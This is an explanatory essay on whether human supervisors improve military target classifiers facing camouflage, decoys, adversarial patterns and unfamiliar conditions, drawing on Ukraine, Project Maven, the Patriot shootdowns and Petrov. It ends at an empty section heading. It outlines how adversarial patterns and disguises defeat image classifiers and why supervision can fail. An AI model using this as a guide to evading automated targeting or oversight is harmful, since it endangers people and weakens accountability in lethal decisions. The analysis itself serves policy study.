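# Human supervision of target classifiers under deception and in unfamiliar conditions

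## How machines identify targets and how enemies defeat them

A target classifier is software that finds objects in images or other sensor data and labels them, for example as a tank, a truck or a civilian car. Armed forces use it because drones and satellites produce more images than analysts can review. The American and Ukrainian forces that use it generally also have a supervisor, a person who reviews the classifier's suggestions and can approve, reject or stop an attack. Specialists disagree about how much the supervisor helps when an enemy is trying to deceive the software. Some Russian trucks were an example of this problem in mid-2026.

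In late May of that year, photographs began to circulate showing Russian military trucks with bold white patterns over their dark paint. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two designs on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then sending cheap drones against supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, among them the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a Hornet operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it without further steering.

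The paint may work because of how the software learns. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that developers feed an algorithm a very large number of labelled images, called training data, and the algorithm finds which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. Developers don't specify that a truck has a cab, a cargo bed and wheels, so the software can use any regularity that separates trucks from other things in the training images. For Russian trucks, a forest-green coat or a painted "Z" would work well. Removing the green would therefore remove some of the evidence the software uses to identify a truck.

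Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, says that the stripes push the vehicles "out of distribution". An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats, cars and airplanes and then shown pictures of house numbers. A striped truck is a milder case, because the kind of object is familiar and only its markings are new. New theatres, weather and sensors can also produce out-of-distribution inputs.

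Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine can collect thousands of images of striped vehicles and retrain the classifier on them. Russia can then change the pattern, and the cycle starts again. Newdick adds that developers could teach a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too much on one pattern may start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle.

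It is unclear whether the stripes have saved any trucks. Marijan points out that paint does little against thermal cameras, which pick up engine heat. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) that the paint would not prevent strikes at all. Neither gave hit rates for striped and plain trucks. The paint could also fool classifiers without preventing strikes, because Ukrainian operators also pick targets themselves, and Humphreys thinks a human "can easily detect the disguise".

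### From pixels to a label and a score

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. A modern classifier passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of these, such as a wheel arch or a gun barrel. The output is a set of boxes drawn around objects, each with a label from a fixed list and a confidence score, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes for object detectors in general. The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. In a targeting system, an object in one of the remaining boxes can become a nomination, which the classifier puts forward for a person to review.

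The classifier can miss a real target or nominate something that is not one, which is called a false target. Lowering the threshold recovers some missed targets but also lets in more false ones. Developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on test images of familiar kinds, so it may not suit an unfamiliar scene such as a road full of striped trucks.

On familiar images, a classifier's confidence score can come close to the probability that it is right, but the score means little on unfamiliar ones because of how it is calculated. In a common design, the last layer produces one raw number per label, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares of 100%. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total. If a classifier's only labels are "truck", "car" and "tank", and an ordinary truck produces the raw numbers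 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives "truck" 94%. If an odd object that matches none of the labels well produces −2, −5 and −6, softmax still gives "truck" 94%, because the result depends only on the gaps between the numbers. The score therefore ranks the available labels against one another without measuring whether any of them fits.

Some detectors avoid this quirk by scoring each label separately or by having a label for background. They still rely on features learned from their training pictures, so they may ignore an unknown object or give it a familiar label with a score above the threshold, as *FindMeIfYouCan* notes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that confidently labels a helicopter on a highway as one of the objects it was trained to recognize.

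The US Air Force had the same problem with missiles. An experimental program had learned from one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. His figures are round, describe one test and come without a count of images, so they indicate that the program was overconfident but not exactly by how much. A supervisor who had used the confidence score to decide which nominations to recheck would have approved most of the errors.

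### Four ways to defeat a classifier

Camouflage is covering, colour or placement that makes a real target hard to detect or recognise. The striped trucks are an example, even though the paint makes them more conspicuous to people. So are the Russian bombers that appeared in 2023 with old tyres across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top. Camouflage usually leads to a missed target. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets his drones meet, "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where the targets stand in the open.

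A decoy is a false object or signal made to pass for a real target, and it leads the classifier to report a false target. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases in the hope of drawing missiles onto empty concrete. A good decoy need not be an out-of-distribution case, because it has the features that the classifier learned to associate with a real target, such as an aircraft. The classifier will therefore probably give it a high confidence score.

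An adversarial pattern is one that someone computes to make a classifier miss or mislabel an object. The attacker starts with a model, works out which small changes to an image lower the score for the correct label, applies them, and repeats until the label changes. Anyone can paint zebra stripes by eye, and the reports on the Russian trucks don't suggest that a computer designed theirs. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute urged the US Navy to test disguises on digital images of its ships, using models trained to produce images that evade a classifier, and then to put the successful markings on real hulls. If an enemy classifier had learned that warships are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, even a change of colour might make it label a destroyer as a container ship, and the enemy would miss a target. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, so a pattern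 could in principle make a classifier label a harmless object as a target.

The article describes two difficulties. Without the enemy's model, the Navy would have to work against its best guess at it, and the markings would have to cover the whole ship because satellites and drones look from above. There are also ways to defeat target recognition besides paint and patterns. Piner and Motes (2021), in *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield*, list near-infrared light and retroreflectors, which bounce light back to its source.

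Classifiers can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. The fullest record comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone footage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Such conditions can make a classifier miss a real target, such as a tank without its turret, or report a false one. In Afghanistan in 2018, the early software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

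### What the supervisor gets to see

Supervision covers several quite different jobs, and the job settles which of these errors a person has any chance to correct.

A supervisor who searches the raw imagery sees everything the sensor recorded, including what the classifier missed. Only this arrangement lets a person find a striped truck that the classifier never boxed. It is also the most laborious, and the Naval Institute article argues that the volume of data already rules it out as a general method. People can also miss targets that are visible in the imagery. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts an American raid during which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

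More often the supervisor approves each nomination. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. The system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after soldiers confirmed the choice. A supervisor in this position sees the box, the label and some of the surrounding picture, and can reject a decoy or a school bus, but is not shown targets the program missed. The pace can also leave little time to look. One officer told Manson of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

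In the loosest arrangement, the machine attacks unless a supervisor, who may be watching several drones at once, stops it. How much the supervisor can see depends on the video link and the seconds left before impact, and if the link is down, the supervisor cannot stop the attack. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) that the corps' drones can recognise and engage a target without an operator, though corps policy leaves the decision to the operator. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) that a Hornet drone can select a truck even without a connection to its pilot.

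These jobs overlap in practice. The Azov officer said that both the AI tools and the operator select targets, so the same person may search the video one moment and approve a nomination the next. The operator might notice a striped truck that the software misses. Newdick similarly says the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera.

### The claim in dispute

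Almost nobody doubts that a careful person can correct some of a classifier's mistakes. People disagree about whether, in rare and hostile cases (camouflage, decoys, adversarial patterns and conditions unlike the training data), a supervisor with the view and time the job allows will correct more errors than they introduce, and by enough to justify the delay. The errors a supervisor introduces include false vetoes, which are rejections of correct nominations.

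Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test images, cannot show whether a supervisor helps against decoys. Suppose a classifier nominates 1,000 objects as targets. Twenty are decoys, and 931 of the other 980 nominations are correct. A supervisor catches 15 of the decoys but also vetoes 19 correct nominations, and changes nothing else. The number of correct decisions drops from 931 to 927, so average accuracy falls slightly even though the share of decoys handled correctly rises from zero to 75%.

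The enemy also chooses how many decoys there are. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations are decoys, and the classifier and supervisor perform at the same rates as before, the classifier alone is right 760 times and the classifier with its supervisor about 895 times. A benchmark fixes the mix of cases in advance, but an opponent who learns that decoys work will build more. In a study for the US Air Force, the National Academies warned more generally that existing test procedures do not carry over directly to AI.

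The published figures on Maven show how easily an average can mislead. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data, reports that Maven's accuracy is roughly 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It gives only an average for the analysts, whose accuracy could fall just as steeply in those conditions, so the overall gap is a weaker argument for keeping people in the system than it appears.

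## The argument that people catch what classifiers miss

People who want a supervisor in the system argue that a classifier can be right nearly all the time and still fail badly in a situation its developers did not foresee, and that a person is then the best protection available. This argument does not require soldiers to be better than software at identifying targets in general. Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, set out a detailed version of it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

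### The person as a fail-safe

Scharre compared weapons that select and attack targets on their own with similar weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. He assumed that both work properly in most conditions and asked how much damage each could do when it failed.

He first argues that testing is limited, because testers can try a system only in conditions they have thought of, and a complex system can go wrong in too many ways to list. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what crossing it would do to the software. A known failure rate can also mislead. A weapon that wrongly attacks friendly forces in one encounter out of 10,000 would do so about 300 times in a war with three million such encounters. For target classifiers,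 images are also scarce. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that carmakers can easily photograph pedestrians from many angles, whereas pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get.

An enemy will look for whatever the testers missed. Everyone at a nuclear power plant is trying to keep it safe, but opponents in war feed a system false data, or they study it and exploit its predictable behavior, as the Russians may have done by painting stripes on their trucks. Retraining deals with tricks that developers have already seen. Scharre wrote in 2015, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, that testers "can only harden a system against known risks".

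Copies of a program also share its flaws. If one drone mistakes a painted outline for a bomber, every drone with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, possibly on the same day. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all go wrong in precisely the same way, so an army of individuals has some protection against mass failure. But his own evidence suggests that many people can share a mistake too. After American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community's culture of "trusting the system without question".

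The last part of the argument is that a person, unlike software, can depart from instructions that the situation has made absurd. A soldier who is given target coordinates, for example, may notice that they match the soldier's own base. Scharre compares the supervisor to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. If a weapon must wait for approval before every attack, one error does not lead automatically to the next. Without this requirement, a drone with a faulty classifier could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and fifty such drones with four missiles each could make 200 wrong attacks.

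The argument is much stronger for halting a weapon after a wrong attack has revealed the flaw than for rejecting the first wrong nomination. In the first Patriot shootdown, the system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile, the electronic signal that should have marked the plane as friendly failed, and the operator accepted the wrong label and authorised the shot. On Scharre's reading, the crews did regain control quickly enough to prevent many more shootdowns after the second. But putting the batteries on standby after the first incident did not prevent the second, which happened when an operator brought one back to ready, either unaware or forgetting that it would then fire by itself.

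Halting also depends on someone finding out that an attack was wrong. The loss of a friendly aircraft is hard to overlook, but a drone crew that destroys a dummy launcher may record a success, and nobody may ever learn about a camouflaged truck that the classifier missed. When deception succeeds, people may therefore see no reason to halt the system.

Scharre gives one good example of a person stopping the first error. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a bomb at coordinates where they expected a Serbian mobile radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the bomb into an empty field. Reviewers later saw an unmistakable Orthodox church on the tape and nothing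 they could identify as a radar. A few seconds can be enough when the object on the screen is plainly the wrong kind of thing, though in this case the error came from the coordinates and nobody had disguised the church.

### A legal duty and a five-second rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, base the same role on the laws of war. They want people to keep three roles in controlling weapons. One is the "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage around a target. The other two concern criminal responsibility and human dignity, and don't depend on how well a supervisor spots errors.

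Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasoning about the fail-safe actor starts from the odd mistakes that classifiers make. Researchers have deliberately fooled image classifiers into labelling school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A soldier would not confuse these things, because people perceive the world differently from machines, a difference that AI experts call the "semantic gap". So software could match or beat soldiers on average and still do worse in particular situations. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions against disproportionate harm to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it is therefore doubtful whether an army may remove a supervisor who could prevent some of the machine's stranger mistakes.

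This version of the argument needs weaker evidence than Scharre's. A duty to protect civilians could justify a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents the errors that kill civilians. The supervisor still has to prevent those errors, though, and the bus and the turtle show only that a person who looks properly at a clear picture knows what is in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini are aware of this. They write about "trained and conscientious" soldiers and an operator who is "substantively involved", and they warn that a person who can only override the machine's decisions is especially prone to trust it too much. They propose requiring a high level of human control by default and letting states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

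Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, updated the argument in April 2026 in a paper called *Hands on the Trigger*. *Hands on the Trigger* stresses that a classifier gives no warning when it meets conditions unlike its training data. Maven's image software had been trained on pictures of the Middle East, mainly Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Maven's users tried to track the movement of refugees, the software was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Enemies can also cause such failures on purpose. In one demonstration, researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a classifier confidently identified it as a speed limit sign. The group concludes that "humans can recognize adversarial attacks that algorithms cannot", drawing on a 2022 essay from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military study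 centre in Germany.

Much of the rest of the paper makes that conclusion harder to accept. The group writes that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify these failures as they happen, and that an operator could not notice that an enemy had tampered with the training data. It also thinks that supervision becomes rubber-stamping in real operations when the machine acts unless somebody stops it. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to respond.

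To give the supervisor more time, the group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defences that must react at once. It bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people understand too little to act sensibly, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. But drivers look at traffic that nobody has disguised, so a supervisor facing decoys may well need longer. The group also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, so it is unclear what five seconds would achieve. It presents the limit as a bare minimum that would have to come with training and better displays.

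### Tests in which the machine failed

Scharre's later book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test that supports this position, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers in a city. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Eight Marines tried, and the software detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The software missed them because they did not look like the walking people it had learned to recognise.

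The published account has no result for a person watching the same video, so we don't know whether a human supervisor would have caught what the classifier missed. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, recalled that "you could hear them giggling" under the box, but a supervisor with only the camera's picture would not have heard that. A moving box would probably have looked suspicious, but the fir tree might not have, since soldiers have long hidden behind branches to fool other soldiers. All eight failures were missed detections, so a supervisor who reviewed only nominations would have had nothing to review. At most, the test is a reason to keep someone watching the raw video. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023.

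General Simpson's account of the Air Force's overconfident missile detector, as summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), also gives no score for analysts looking at the same near-vertical images. People who had learned to recognise missiles from the side might also have struggled from above, although it is hard to believe that they would have been as confident as the detector.

Only Maven has published figures comparing it with people, 84% for analysts and roughly 60% for the software. Bloomberg published them in February 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the figures come from tests, and the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

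These numbers support the case for supervision more than they may seem to. Suppose the analysts and the software judged the same 100 images, and the software got 40 wrong and the analysts 16. Even if the software also got those 16 wrong, the analysts would have been right about the other 24, so they would have correctly judged at least 60% of the images the software got wrong. The published summaries do not establish that both judged the same images. The calculation also describes analysts working alone, and an analyst who sees the software's answer first may answer differently.

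How much a supervisor can help also depends on the kind of error. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first Maven algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after its combat trials began. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Both can be true if, for example, software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video but also draws boxes around 100 rocks and trees. It has then found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its boxes are wrong. A supervisor who reviews only the boxes can reject the rocks and trees but will never see the 20 missing vehicles. A single figure such as 60% therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall the supervisor could correct.

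Another Army comparison favours the machine. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, told an interviewer that soldiers who recognised close to 70% of the threats on a set of flashcards often became gunners. He said the Army's target recognition software could identify as many as 98% of such images, and much faster. Osborn, defence editor of *The National Interest*, reported the remarks. The 70% was a standard for choosing gunners and the 98% was a best case, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better the software is. But the 84% and 60% from Maven aren't fixed either, and better software could reverse that result.

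Public figures from 2026 cover speed more than accuracy. In May, GZERO Media (2026) reported the journalist Katrina Manson's account that Maven could handle around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson thinks that people's ability to check the results is quietly eroding. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is more optimistic. It argues that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, partly because people validate the labels that its AI models produce. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This lack of evidence leaves the supervisors' contribution as uncertain as the software's.

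*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested professional analysts on deceptive pictures, although these were AI-generated images and not decoys. The analysts scored 72% at telling real images from fakes, where guessing would score 50%. Non-experts had scored about 75% on the larger collection that the images came from, so the analysts' profession seems to have given them no advantage. After a 30-minute course the analysts scored 82%, which still meant misjudging nearly one image in five. They became better at recognising real images, by about 14 percentage points, so the course did not simply make them more suspicious. This is encouraging for supervision, because recognising more real images is equivalent to making fewer false vetoes.

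### Petrov's five missiles

The most famous case of a person overruling a machine involved a missile warning system, not an image classifier. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Soviet doctrine required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. As Scharre tells it, Petrov judged that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense and that the new computer system had probably made an error, so he reported a malfunction. His reasoning may have been less orderly on the night, since Scharre cites a 1999 *Washington Post* article titled "I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut". Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

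Petrov doubted the satellite warning because it did not fit his idea of a real attack, not because he read the data better than the computer did. A supervisor can sometimes do the same with a nomination, for instance by wondering why an enemy would leave a valuable bomber in the open with no fuel trucks or ground crew nearby. But sunlight caused Petrov's false alarm, and no one was trying to deceive him. An opponent who wanted the Soviets to believe in an attack would have simulated hundreds of missiles, just as a careful maker of decoys would add the fuel trucks.

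The case also can't show how reliable such judgement is. Scharre describes other false alarms in which people took longer to recognise the machine's error. In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and officers at first believed that a Soviet attack was under way. Early warning radars showed them that it wasn't, but a second, independent sensor is a different safeguard from an officer's common sense. The next year a faulty computer chip led commanders to tell Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to inform President Carter when NORAD discovered the mistake.

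There is also a statistical problem with learning from nuclear alarms, because no real attack ever came. An officer who dismissed every warning would have had a perfect record, and the history cannot include a case of someone wrongly dismissing a real attack. In contrast, many of the nominations that supervisors of target classifiers review are real targets, and a habit of disbelief would let those escape.

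Attacks have also gone wrong when a person was present. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation of one case by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. During the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack. The friends were killed and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected the labourer's claim. If the report is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person made the fatal judgement about the people inside it.

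In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* attributes the strike to an AI system's use of data from before the school opened a decade ago. A person could have corrected this error as Petrov did, by looking beyond what the machine had supplied. People were involved in the decision, but according to Noema no one took the time to compare the old data with the latest satellite pictures. American doctrine provides for checking the intelligence behind a target, a step known as target vetting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this step as optional and says it is unclear whether anyone began it.

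## The arguments that supervision adds little, or helps only under certain conditions

People took part in the decision to strike the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, and none of them noticed that the data was out of date. Some specialists see such lapses as the normal result of asking tired and hurried people to check a machine, and would rather put the effort into designing and testing the weapon. Others accept most of the evidence about human weakness but think supervisors can still help if the armed force gives them other information, enough time, good training and real authority to say no.

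### The soldier who does not exist

Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that people who object to autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts accordingly. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, accepts that people can judge well but doubts that they reliably do so in combat.

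Heller's main example comes from Human Rights Watch, which imagined a soldier meeting children with toy guns and their frightened mother. The group argued that a person would understand the scene, while a machine might shoot. Heller points out that the soldier must recognize that the mother is afraid, not angry, and that the children are playing and therefore not taking part in the fighting, and must then lower a weapon that is already raised. If the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and the boys are fifteen years old, Heller argues that a fatal mistake becomes very likely.

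Heller supports this with decades of psychological research, some of it on people whose work resembles a supervisor's. In one set of experiments, operators of the Patriot air defence system judged aircraft whose movements gave conflicting clues. The researchers changed only the order of the clues, and the operators relied more on a misleading clue when it came early. A supervisor usually sees the classifier's label before studying the picture, so a wrong label may have the same effect. Experience may not help much. In six 18-minute simulations, experienced naval officers assessing incoming aircraft showed the same biases as trainees.

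The 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan shows how similar human and machine errors can be. The attackers expected a Taliban base, and they took the building's arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had arches too, although arches are common in the region. They relied on an incidental feature, much as a classifier does when it identifies trucks by their green paint.

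Heller thinks that supervising a machine adds problems of its own. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, and they do so more as the machine becomes more accurate. Reminding them that it makes mistakes can lead them to ignore it when it is right, which is how some scholars explain the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. People also cannot stay fully alert for hours, or switch instantly from idle watching to hard thinking when the machine nominates a target. He considers human control of target selection impossible with a swarm of drones.

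Most of this research concerns judgements about people's intentions, or decisions to shoot under stress. It is weaker evidence about whether a supervisor can recognise an object. In police experiments that Heller describes, officers mistakenly shot Black suspects more often than white ones. The suspect's race affected how sure officers needed to be before they fired, but not how well they could tell a gun from a phone. Similarly, stress might make a supervisor approve nominations too readily without damaging their ability to recognise a bus. Heller also treats object recognition as a task that machines already do particularly well, but decoys and camouflage attack that ability.

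### Why people are easy to deceive

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Richards Heuer wrote about the deception of intelligence analysts, who try to work out what an enemy intends. He argued that when evidence is unclear, people see largely what they expect to see, and that they form impressions quickly and then fit new information into them.

One of the experiments he cites found that people who first see a blurred image have trouble recognising it even after it becomes clearer. Drone operators often see targets in this order, because a distant vehicle is a few pixels wide and grows as the drone approaches. An operator who decides early that the smudge is a missile launcher may keep seeing one as the image gets clearer. But the American weapons officer over Kosovo expected a radar and still recognised a church in the last seconds.

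Heuer concludes from this that it is much easier to strengthen an enemy's belief than to change it. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans kept believing the agent was loyal, however blatant these attempts were. By the same logic, a dummy launcher will work best where the other side already expects launchers. Supervisors who, like Petrov, ask whether an alarm makes sense in context will then have more trouble catching the error, because the context will also suggest that the launcher is real.

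The problem is worse when information arrives in small pieces. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined all the accumulated evidence together. Supervisors who review nominations one at a time could make the same mistake. Ten launchers that have not moved for a month would look suspicious as a group, although each looks normal by itself.

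Telling supervisors to watch for deception can also cause errors. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they remember examples, and successful deceptions are memorable. Heuer therefore expects people to see deception more often than it occurs. A supervisor who did so would veto some correct nominations. In the earlier example, the supervisor caught 15 of 20 decoys and wrongly rejected 19 of 931 correct nominations. Suppose a warning about decoys led the supervisor to catch 18 decoys but reject a tenth of the correct nominations, or about 93. The warning would prevent three more attacks on decoys but let about 74 more real targets escape.

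Heuer's evidence came mostly from laboratories, and he admitted that it is hard to prove that any particular historical blunder had these causes. The analysts he described often had to give an almost instant diagnosis and rarely had time later to reexamine all the evidence. He still thought people could be of some use against deception, and he recommended aids to help analysts weigh evidence and, in some circumstances, a separate staff whose whole job is to look for deception.

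### Building safety into the machine

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks designers should not count on the supervisor. His CNAS report, *Technology Roulette* (2018), says that keeping humans in the loop appears "to be of little and declining benefit". New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another, so Danzig expects accidents and sabotage that nobody can reliably predict. Regaining control once a force depends on a technology is very costly and may be impossible.

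Supervision is also weak when a machine supplies everything the supervisor knows about a target, because the supervisor is then not an independent check on the machine. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based partly on an interview with Danzig, points out that pilots and missile crews rarely see the enemy directly and instead see what computers have collected and combined. The article gives the hypothetical example of software that labels construction workers carrying pipes as fighters with rocket launchers, and asks whether anyone would have time to check.

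How serious this is depends on what the display shows. A supervisor who sees only a red symbol on a map has no evidence to check the label against. A drone operator who sees the live video can compare the label with the picture, although both may come from a single camera pointed at a convincing decoy.

Danzig takes as his model the protection around nuclear weapons, which includes physical controls and agreements between states. He suggests built-in off switches, such as the one that shut down the Stuxnet computer virus after a set time, and red teams, groups of outsiders who look for ways to make a design fail. He also wants designers to limit the damage from failures and make recovery easier. For example, a drone could stop attacking after an hour or outside a fixed area. Such a limit would work even if nobody had noticed that the drone was attacking the wrong things, whereas a supervisor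 has to notice the error before stopping the attack. But it would not help the drone tell a decoy from a launcher inside the area.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research also doubted that adding a person would be enough. It warned in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that failures in closely connected systems can spread before operators understand them. It cited aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' mental workload and reduced their understanding of the situation.

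### Certification before use

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, wants people to exercise control before launch. Her 2019 essay in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is lawful and state the conditions under which it stays lawful. Separate tests would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack that kind of target better than people could in similar circumstances.

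Cummings uses two American disasters to explain why she finds live control disappointing. In 1994, F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. The people who chose and approved the target had far more chance to prevent the error than the crew who released the bomb. Cummings says a Tomahawk cruise missile is already more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets.

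Cummings does not apply this conclusion to targets that move or appear unexpectedly. Her essay shows a classifier that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in ordinary positions but not in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. Overturned vehicles are common in war. She therefore wrote in 2019 that people must still identify moving and unexpected targets, and that a machine should take over only after proving significantly better at it. Classifiers have improved since, but Maven's software still scored well below human analysts in figures published in 2024, so it would not have met her standard. Her position on disguised trucks and mobile launchers was closer to that of supervision's defenders than her criticism of "illusory" human control suggests.

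Heller adopts her proposal and goes further. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he wants certification to replace live control. The people who program and activate a weapon work before the battle, with time to think and not under fire, so they should make fewer of the errors he describes.

People who certify a classifier in advance also know less about the battle. A well-rested team that approved a truck classifier in April 2026 could not have known about the striped trucks whose photographs began to circulate in late May. Certification allows calmer judgement but relies on older information. This is a good trade-off for a bridge, which will look the same next month, but a much worse one for a vehicle that the enemy can repaint overnight.

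### Conditions under which a supervisor could help

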